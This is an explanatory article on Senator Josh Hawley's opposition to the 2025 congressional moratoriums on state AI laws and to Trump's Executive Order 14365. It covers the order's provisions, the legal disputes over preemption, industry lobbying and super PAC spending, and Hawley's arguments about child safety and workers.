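# Josh Hawley's opposition to Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

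## The attempts in Congress to block state AI laws, May to early December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence and to use federal grants to pressure states that have such laws. Republican leaders in Congress had already tried and failed twice in the previous seven months to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposed both attempts. The dispute was about who should write the rules for AI when Congress had written very few.

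Hawley has been a senator since January 2019. As Missouri's attorney general for the two years before that, he opened investigations into Google and Facebook. In the Senate, he has sponsored bills to curb the market power of the largest technology companies and to narrow their legal protection for what users post.

### Preemption and the state laws at issue

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law or where Congress means to regulate a whole field alone. Congress can also pass a statute that explicitly bars states from enforcing certain laws, which is called express preemption. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 was an example.

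Preempting state law normally takes an act of Congress, because the Supremacy Clause gives precedence to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, and a president cannot make a statute alone. A federal agency can displace state law by a rule, but only under powers Congress has given it. The National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* (2025) illustrates this limit with a Supreme Court case about an Oregon law that allowed doctors to help terminally ill patients die. The Justice Department tried to stop the doctors by reinterpreting federal drug law, and the Court ruled against it because Congress had not clearly authorized the step.

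The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that it does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement. When Congress did preempt state laws, it usually aimed to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to stop a few outlying states from setting the rules for everyone, and to draw on federal expertise. Supporters of the 2025 proposals repeatedly cited the first two aims but had no federal replacement for the state laws they wanted to block.

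The state laws at risk varied. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care against discrimination. In testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer pointed out that Colorado legislators had voted to delay the act and that Jared Polis, the state's Democratic governor, had asked Congress to preempt laws of this type. Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, so only the second attempt threatened it. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) describes it as a set of transparency, safety and accountability duties for developers. Developers of the most advanced models must publish their plans for managing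 catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

### The budget bill, May to July 2025

At a hearing on 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states would issue no comprehensive AI rules. Altman was unsure what the phrase meant but liked the idea of a single federal approach with a "light touch".

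Five days later the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. It went into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that carried much of Trump's agenda. The moratorium would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into 'big, beautiful bill' could be deleted*. It covered both existing and future laws. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

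Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI rules should be uniform nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, one of its main proponents, warned of fifty states going in fifty directions, and Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that a "hodgepodge" of rules would slow American companies and give adversaries an advantage. These are serious arguments for one national rule but weaker ones for a period with no rule, and Hawley criticized the moratorium on roughly that ground.

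Hawley's first reported comments came within days of the House vote. "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," he told NOTUS, referring to the AI provision. He suggested that individuals have a right to protect their personal information, and artists their songs and writing, and said Congress should be giving people more rights in the age of AI. He made a federalism argument to Business Insider, saying that states should be able to try out the regimes they think will work for them. He added that AI needed "some sensible oversight".

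The moratorium also might violate the Senate's Byrd rule. Republicans were moving the package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real effect on the budget out of such bills. A plain ban on state enforcement looked like a policy measure rather than a budget measure, and Cruz himself doubted that it would survive.

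So on 5 June he rewrote it. His version offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a fund of more than $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. A state that wanted the new money had to pause its AI rules. States could refuse the grant, but how much they would lose by refusing was in dispute all month. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported a committee aide's statement that the condition would also apply to BEAD money the government had not yet committed. The agency in charge had said six months earlier that it had committed all of it. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a loophole put the whole $42 billion at risk.

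Hawley still opposed the measure after the change. His spokesperson confirmed to Roll Call that he was drafting an amendment with Democrats to remove the new language. *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue* (Whitford and Hughes, 2025) reported that on 12 June he called the measure "bad" and "extremely broadly written". The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared Cruz's version on 22 June, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted.

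On 23 June Hawley told NOTUS that he did not know whether enough Republicans would back his amendment, and said only that "all options are on the table". The next day, on the podcast of the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, he said that if opponents could not get the moratorium out of the current bill, "we'll come back with another bill on the floor that will strip it ...".

On 25 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sent a letter, which Hawley also signed, asking Senate majority leader John Thune to drop the provision, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*. PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025) recorded Rand Paul of Kentucky as the third signer. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so an amendment with every Democrat's support needed four Republicans. The Tribune named four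 firm opponents: the three signers and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Thune still expected "some version" of the moratorium to stay in, although the Tribune reported that the parliamentarian was still reviewing whether it put the whole $42 billion at risk.

Cruz spent the last weekend of June trying to win over Blackburn, the most important of the four, with concessions. They agreed on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for child-safety laws and for laws like the ELVIS Act, which matters a great deal to Nashville's music industry. Critics said that even with these exemptions, states would lose the power to enforce any AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). On the night of 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment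 to strike the whole provision. She said the language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025).

The Senate adopted the amendment after four in the morning on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

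The 99-1 vote was "a clear rejection" of the federal effort, as Hung (2026) writes in a law journal article on the provision, but the margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed a moratorium. Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the deal collapsed, and he maintained that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had continued to support it. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, a leading opponent, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. In May, most Republican senators whom NOTUS approached had liked the policy's aims. Pressure from outside the Senate had meanwhile grown. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

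Hawley helped defeat the moratorium, but Blackburn's change of mind decided the outcome. He was among the first Republican senators to oppose the moratorium and one of the most vocal, and his threat to offer an amendment helped make a floor fight likely. The amendment that passed was Blackburn's and Cantwell's.

### The defense bill, November and December 2025

Cruz told The Dispatch in July that the moratorium would "absolutely" return. Hawley had turned to AI's possible effect on jobs. In the publication's article *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*, he asked whether America would still have assistants, accountants, lawyers, factory workers and truck drivers, and said that if the enthusiasts were right, the economy faced a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

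The second attempt began on 17 November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans were "looking at" putting the moratorium into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress treats this annual defense bill as one it must pass, so members often use it to pass measures that would struggle alone. But Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters would need votes from Democrats.

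Nobody published a text of the proposal. Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* describes it as another ten-year ban, but Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), a report on the proposal's withdrawal, says the wording was never clear. Hawley and the other opponents were therefore arguing against the general idea and what they remembered of the summer's drafts.

Trump endorsed the idea on 18 November. In a Truth Social post, he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and claimed that it could both protect children and prevent censorship. Duball observed in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that in the summer the public had known of Trump's support only through Cruz. An open endorsement might have led earlier dissenters to support the idea. The draft order leaked a day later, showing that the White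 House was preparing to act without Congress if necessary.

Hawley did not support the revived moratorium. Duball reports, without quoting him, that he alluded to stronger industry lobbying as the reason for its return. He was blunter on 3 December, when he told the radio program *Washington Watch* that interest in a moratorium was "being driven by big tech and Silicon Valley" and that the companies would "spend any amount of money on it". There is decent evidence that the industry was pushing for one. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes a powerful coalition of technology companies behind the effort, backed by the White House's AI chief. Quartz cites the watchdog group Issue One's count of $50 million in federal lobbying by technology and AI companies in the first nine months of 2025. However, that total covers everything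 the companies lobbied on, and Cruz had wanted the moratorium back since July for reasons of his own. Lobbying probably contributed to the revival, but Hawley offered no proof that it was the cause.

On 2 December, Scalise conceded to reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but said Republicans were "still looking at other places". Hawley responded on social media, "Good. This is a terrible provision and should remain OUT."

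He gave his fullest explanation the next evening on *Washington Watch*, in remarks quoted at length in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). He said a moratorium would keep states from stopping deepfake pornography, protecting children online and guarding their images and communications. He granted that some state had probably passed a "crazy regulation", but said that this was what federalism was for. He added that many of the laws he had in mind came from Republican states with Republican governors. His argument focused much more on children than it had in May, when he talked about artists and personal data. In the months between, parents at a September Senate hearing had asked for stricter rules on chatbots, and in October he had introduced the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill to keep AI companion chatbots away from minors.

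Hawley did want a federal law. In early December he told Fox News that it was good news that the moratorium had been kept out of the bill, but that "Congress needs to act". He said he agreed with those who wanted Congress to create one standard, and that it could "start by banning chat bots for minors".

Hawley's own words show that he opposed removing state laws without replacing them, which both attempts would have done. The Institute for Law & AI says the summer version would have nearly wiped out state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing", and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* found no federal framework attached to the proposal for the defense bill. It is less clear whether he would have accepted preemption in exchange for a good federal law. Blackburn said explicitly in July that Congress could not block the states until it passed preemptive laws on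 children's safety and privacy online, but Hawley named no such terms. A federal ban on chatbots for minors could either replace stricter state laws or coexist with them, and his defense of the states as laboratories, if he meant it strictly, would count against preemption even with a federal standard in place.

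## What the order says and who in industry supported it

Nine days after Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure, Trump signed an order that had a similar aim, using existing presidential powers. The order tells federal officials to sue over some state AI laws, withhold money from states that have them, and look for federal powers that might override those laws. No provision blocks states from enacting or enforcing AI rules, although *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) introduces the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of such rules.

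### The provisions and their deadlines

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to sustain the country's AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Officials must judge state laws by whether they conflict with that policy. This test is loose because almost any rule burdens somebody, and the order never defines the "onerous" laws it singles out.

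The Attorney General had 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Task Force can sue on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies onerous laws and laws the Task Force should consider. At a minimum, the evaluation must identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Task Force can also sue over laws that Commerce leaves out.

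Commerce had the same 90 days to set conditions on the remaining BEAD money. In June 2025, the administration had restructured the program and withdrawn approval for "non-deployment" spending, meaning anything other than building broadband networks. The order makes states with a law on the onerous list ineligible for non-deployment money, as far as federal law allows. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for this part of the program, so critics overstate the risk when they say the order threatens all $42 billion. The order reaches more states than Cruz's last drafts from the summer, which threatened only states that accepted a share of the new $500 million. Under the order, any state with a law on the list can lose money.

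A broader grant provision, which has no deadline, requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants. Each agency must determine whether it may require states either to have no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. Bullock estimated that state and local governments receive about a trillion dollars a year in federal grants, more than a quarter of it discretionary, but could not say how much of that was legitimately at risk.

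The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must also open a proceeding, within 90 days of Commerce identifying the state laws, on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The reasoning is apparently that a model deceives its users if a state has made it answer less truthfully. The order gives the example of Colorado's AI Act, which it claims may force models "to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently.

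Finally, the order requires the president's science adviser and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. Sacks also has a consulting role in the lawsuits, the Commerce evaluation, the review of discretionary grants and the work of both regulators.

Most of this was already in the draft order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which the AI policy publication Transformer published in full. The draft attacked California's SB 53 and accused advocates of such laws of spreading fear to capture regulation. The final version kept the lawsuits and the grant conditions, but it dropped both attacks and narrowed some of the instructions. The draft did not limit the Task Force to challenging state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and it would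 have penalized states for any law that Commerce identified, onerous or not. The final version added limits on the recommendation to Congress and a promise that a national framework would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) links the delay between the two versions to opposition in Congress, including from Republicans.

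### The exceptions and a chatbot law for minors

By December Hawley was arguing mainly about children, and at first sight the order gives him what he wanted. Section 8(b) lists state laws that the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting". They are "otherwise lawful" AI laws on:

- child safety protections;
- computing and data center infrastructure, except that the recommendation may still propose general reforms to permitting;
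- the state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics "as shall be determined".

These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce evaluation, grants and the two regulators contain no similar exceptions. But Sacks gave a broader assurance when Trump signed the order, according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025): "Kid safety, we're going to protect. We're not pushing back on that."

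Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, accused Sacks of "deliberately pushing misinformation" on this point to Republican governors. Mock's essay *Tomorrow's Mess*, from the National Education Policy Center, argues that whether the government challenges a child-safety law depends entirely on whether Sacks considers it onerous. PACT's *Trump's AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States* likewise finds no child-safety exception to the threat of litigation.

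Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, reads the text the same way but expects a different result. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) She predicts that officials will treat the exceptions as a guide to the whole order, because suing states over child protection would be politically disastrous and there are too few staff to challenge every state AI law anyway. This is plausible, but officials can change their minds, and some evidence against her prediction soon appeared. MacKenzie, in *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, describes White House pressure on Utah's Republican legislature to abandon a bill on children's safety and AI transparency.

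For example, a state might ban companion chatbots for under-18s, prohibit other chatbots from giving minors information about suicide methods, and require companies to report serious incidents to the state.

The Task Force could sue if the Attorney General decided that the law was more than minimally burdensome. It might argue that the law burdens developers in other states, or that restricting what a chatbot can tell a teenager violates the First Amendment. The state could not use the child-safety exception as a defense, because the exception does not cover lawsuits. Even if it did, the order's closing section says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

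Commerce would have to look closely at the rule on suicide methods, because information about those methods can be true. Pfefferkorn discusses a similar example, a ban on telling minors how to make a noose. She agrees that it technically falls under the order's language on truthful outputs, but thinks a challenge is unlikely. If Commerce listed the state's law as onerous, the state would lose its non-deployment BEAD money. Other agencies might also ask the state to stop enforcing the law in return for grants.

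The FCC and FTC could affect only parts of the law. An FCC standard might override the requirement for incident reports, and the FTC might treat the rule on suicide methods as preempted in its statement. Neither action would obviously affect the ban on companion chatbots, because the ban does not require a model to change a truthful answer or a company to disclose anything.

The exception would help only at the last step, when Sacks and the science adviser recommend legislation to Congress. They could not propose preempting the law if it was otherwise lawful and counted as child protection. Congress could still ignore their recommendation and preempt the law.

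### The legal dispute

An executive order can direct federal officials, but it cannot void a state law. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock notes that the draft order did not claim to do so. The order's effect therefore depends on what courts accept, what powers the regulators have, and how badly states need the federal money.

Sacks suggested two days before the signing that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce. That power belongs to Congress, which had just declined to use it. The administration needs a different doctrine for its lawsuits, the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have long held that the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress also limits what states may do to that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law.

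The doctrine has three parts. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favor its own. It may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders, although how far this rule still applies is disputed. And under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

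Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) applied the doctrine to state AI laws in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, three months before the order. Both work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Transformer noticed that the draft order's provision on interstate commerce closely resembled their idea.

Critics cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NPR that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time" and that the Court had just approved it. Bullock takes the case to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately discriminates against outsiders. Even supporters of the commerce argument concede that most AI laws do not. On this view, legislatures should decide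 whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens.

Perault and Ramaswamy respond that six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and that the majority stressed that pork producers could change all their farms, separate the pork meant for California, or leave the state's market. A small AI developer may not have such options. Someone who releases a model for anyone to download cannot easily keep it out of New York, and could face liability there because another company used it. Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law for controlling sales outside the state.

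Their argument is strongest against laws that govern how companies build models, wherever they build them. It is much weaker against a chatbot law that protects children inside the state, and they say that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They have also become less confident that courts can apply the test. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, April 2026) says that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh costs against benefits well. Bullock thought the Task Force might defeat some state law on commerce grounds, but probably not the laws that the draft named.

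The regulators' powers look even weaker. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called attempts to base it on the FCC's governing statute "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FTC can publish its views, but a policy statement generally cannot preempt a state law by itself.

Bullock thought the grant conditions were the part of the draft most likely to influence states, but was unsure whether they were legal. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions by trying to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. States could make the same arguments about broadband money. However, a state might drop a bill just to avoid years of litigation, and Bullock expected Republican states to have more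 reason than Democratic ones to avoid a fight with the administration. If so, the conditions would put the most pressure on the Republican-led states whose laws Hawley had defended.

### The industry's case

States enacted more than 100 AI laws in 2024, while Congress enacted none. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that compliance costs do not shrink with the size of the company. A large developer has hundreds of lawyers, while a start-up may not have one. If several states each require impact assessments, audits and safety protocols, they argue, a small company has to move money and engineers away from its product, and the largest companies gain an advantage from rules meant to restrain them. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

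This argument is the best reply to Hawley's claim that preemption mainly serves big technology companies. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and profits when they succeed, but that financial interest does not make the argument wrong.

Supporters of the order argue that the United States leads China in AI but could lose that lead. They say that a country where one government sets the rules can move faster than one where fifty do, and that falling behind would do far more harm than a few years of light regulation. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the signing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had warned that state laws could overwhelm a young industry and harm American competitiveness. Trump said that companies could not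 seek "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

Trump's version is exaggerated, since neither Colorado's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, a commentary by Aalok Mehta for the Washington think tank CSIS, is a useful check on both arguments because Mehta calls preemption "a worthwhile goal". He accepts that a patchwork of state privacy laws already burdens small companies and expects AI laws to cause real problems in time, but he finds "little evidence to date" that they have slowed AI development much. The case for one national standard is therefore stronger than the case for acting against state laws before that standard exists.

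### The backers and their money

Bloomberg Government describes the order as the culmination of months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials regularly call the venture firm before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect companies' AI plans.

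Trade groups welcomed the order at once. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), whose members sell and use AI, commended Trump and warned that fragmented laws could deprive small businesses of tools they need to grow. The *AIN Executive Order Statement* from the American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, called the patchwork of state laws "an existential threat to Little Tech". NetChoice, an association of internet companies, praised the order's attention to free speech.

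All three also looked to Congress for a national standard. A later president can revoke an executive order, and companies plan for longer than one term. Crenshaw said only a federal framework would make the policy permanent.

OpenAI evidently objected to particular kinds of state law more than to state laws in general. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported in March 2025 that the company had cited Chinese competition in asking for relief from state AI bills. In the same proposals, OpenAI conceded that preemption "will require an act of Congress", which the National Law Review expected opponents of the order to quote in court. By May 2026, Semafor was reporting that OpenAI wanted state regulation and that the White House had approved the strategy.

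OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the industry's main political operation, Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025 that he and Andreessen Horowitz were backing this network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates) with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties. In November, its advocacy arm began a $10 million campaign for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo. By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that all $25 million the main group raised in the first quarter came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

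Leading the Future denies that it opposes state laws as such. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, told CNBC that the group wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI models. Yet the group spent about $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the state legislator who had helped lead work on that act.

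Bores lost his primary in June 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's analysis of the spending for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to the summary, Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

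Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that before the midterms, the industry donated more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. This total includes money from Anthropic, which has funded Public First, so it does not measure support for preemption. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost.

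## How Hawley and other Republicans responded to the order, November 2025 to January 2026

Hawley is not known to have commented publicly on the order in the seven weeks after Trump signed it. Criticism from him would not have been surprising, since he had blamed technology companies' money for the moratorium and the same companies had lobbied for the order. News reports often give the impression that he did respond, because they place his remarks about bills in Congress next to news of the order.

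### Hawley's statements in date order

Just before the signing, the Washington Examiner listed Hawley among the Trump allies who had warned against preempting state AI laws. It quoted him from October, before the draft order leaked, saying that he wanted to protect children from exploitation and deepfake pornography, "and I want the states to be able to do that".

The draft order leaked on 19 November. Two days later, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Hawley and two governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, thought Trump had abandoned his base for big technology companies. It quoted both governors but not Hawley. A Washington Post story from the same period, which the Daily Herald ran as *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*, attributed to all three the broader complaint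 that AI's rapid growth could undermine the party's populist appeal. Hawley probably opposed the planned order, but neither report quotes him saying so.

On 9 December, the day after Trump announced that he would sign an order that week, Hawley came closest to commenting on it. "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though," he told Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*. The article was about the coming order, so his first sentence may have referred to it. But "moratorium" was the usual word for the bills in Congress, and his second sentence reads most naturally as a complaint about Congress.

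On the day of the signing, an NPR article on Michigan Public's website quoted a post in which Hawley called the measure "a terrible provision". The article correctly linked the post to the defense bill, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for his opinion of the order. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025) also mentioned his opposition only in connection with the defense bill.

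Trump signed the order on the evening of 11 December. By the next afternoon, no Republican in Congress who had urged caution on AI had condemned it, and only Blackburn had commented, according to *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails*, a Center Square report published by Beecher Local. The report called Hawley "conspicuously silent", along with Senator Ron Johnson and Representatives Chip Roy of Texas and Thomas Massie of Kentucky. Less than a day had passed since the signing, so this silence alone means little.

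Four days later The Hill reported that Republicans worried about AI were unhappy that Trump had gone around Congress, "even if they're holding back from criticizing the president directly". AlterNet's *MAGA slams Trump for 'humiliating' and 'entirely unenforceable' assault on states' rights* repeats that passage and quotes two critics, Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia. In January, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) did count Hawley among those who reacted against the signed order. That fits everything else Hawley had said about state laws, but it is a reporter's description of his position.

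Hawley gave a long interview that month for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*. Axios described him as an opponent of efforts to block state AI rules, citing Cruz's moratoriums as its example. Hawley himself talked about chatbots, jobs and electricity bills. He was friendly about Trump, saying they had discussed child safety and the effect of data centers on household bills. On electricity bills, he said, "I obviously appreciate his position".

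It is unclear why he held back. He wanted Congress to pass several AI bills, which Trump would have to sign. Axios also noted that he might run for president in 2028, when he would need Trump's voters. Or he may have thought the order was too legally weak to be worth fighting. He opposed the policy behind the order much more clearly than the order itself.

### His argument about children

Hawley has never set out his case in numbered steps, but his remarks amount to this:

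1. AI chatbots have seriously harmed children.
2. The companies will not make their products safe for children unless the law compels them.
3. Congress has not passed such a law, and states can.
4. Therefore nobody should stop states from protecting children, and Congress should act too.

Hawley based the first step largely on what parents told him. In the January interview he said that his views had hardened after he met parents whose children had killed or hurt themselves after using chatbots. He said that "seeing the evidence of the chats" and how widespread the problem was "convinced me, to my core" that Congress had to act. Several families had sued chatbot developers in 2025, alleging that the apps caused mental illness or led teenagers to take their own lives. It is hard to prove what caused a particular suicide, but Hawley's argument only requires that chatbots sometimes make things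 worse.

Hawley supports the second step by pointing to the companies' profits. "I have no doubt that these companies are going to get filthy rich," he told Axios, before asking whether AI would be good for children or parents. He returned to the theme in March 2026 (Axios, *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"*, 2026). He implies that companies will not willingly turn away profitable users. There is some evidence for this in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which describes a companion app, featuring an anime girl in a bikini, that an app store rated suitable for ages four and up.

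The second step is too strong as an absolute claim. Lawsuits can cost a company a lot of money, which gives it a reason to protect children even without a new law. But families can sue only after the harm has happened, so it is reasonable to think that companies left alone would do less than a good law would require.

The third step is partly out of date because Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them quickly. Deepfake pornography was one of Hawley's main examples of what states must be free to fight, and an executive order cannot weaken a federal statute. No comparable federal law covered companion chatbots for minors.

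The order's exception for child-safety laws covers only the recommendation to Congress, as The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) explains. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* is therefore wrong to say that the order excludes these laws from legal challenges.

Some critics overstated the order's threat to child-safety laws. The order names no child-safety law as a target. Futurism claimed that numerous child-safety rules were "on the chopping block", but the first law it cited was California's AI safety testing and disclosure law, which is mainly about catastrophic risks.

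The laws most at risk are those that restrict what chatbots may tell minors or that force companies to disclose information. Florida's proposed "AI bill of rights", which DeSantis announced on 4 December, included parental controls and limits on chatbots, so it might have qualified as onerous. Criminal laws look much safer. The Justice Department seems very unlikely to sue over Texas's ban on using AI to create sexually explicit content featuring children, or over Florida's penalties for AI child pornography.

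The White House replied that it would be selective about which state laws it challenged. Sacks said the order was not "an amnesty or moratorium" and "does not mean the Administration will challenge every State AI law". Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

If the administration keeps that promise, most of Hawley's argument against the order no longer applies. But legislators writing a chatbot bill have to decide whether to trust the promise. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI risks, told NPR that the order would have a "huge" chilling effect on states even if courts overturned all of it.

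### His argument about workers

Hawley's second argument is about who pays for AI and who gains from it:

1. AI will replace many workers, and its data centers will raise household electricity bills.
2. Most of the gains will go to a small number of rich companies.
3. Government has a duty to make sure that AI is good for working people.
4. Therefore government should put limits on AI companies instead of clearing their way.

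He made this case most broadly in a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference. *ICYMI* (2025), a release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, summarizes the speech as a warning about the threat to "the working man". In the passage that Toscano and Stone later tested on voters, Hawley said that AI was "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and was helping to install "a rich and powerful elite". In January he made a more concrete argument, telling Axios that for people who already found their bills too high, the idea that a Silicon Valley company would "jack up utility prices" was "not speculative".

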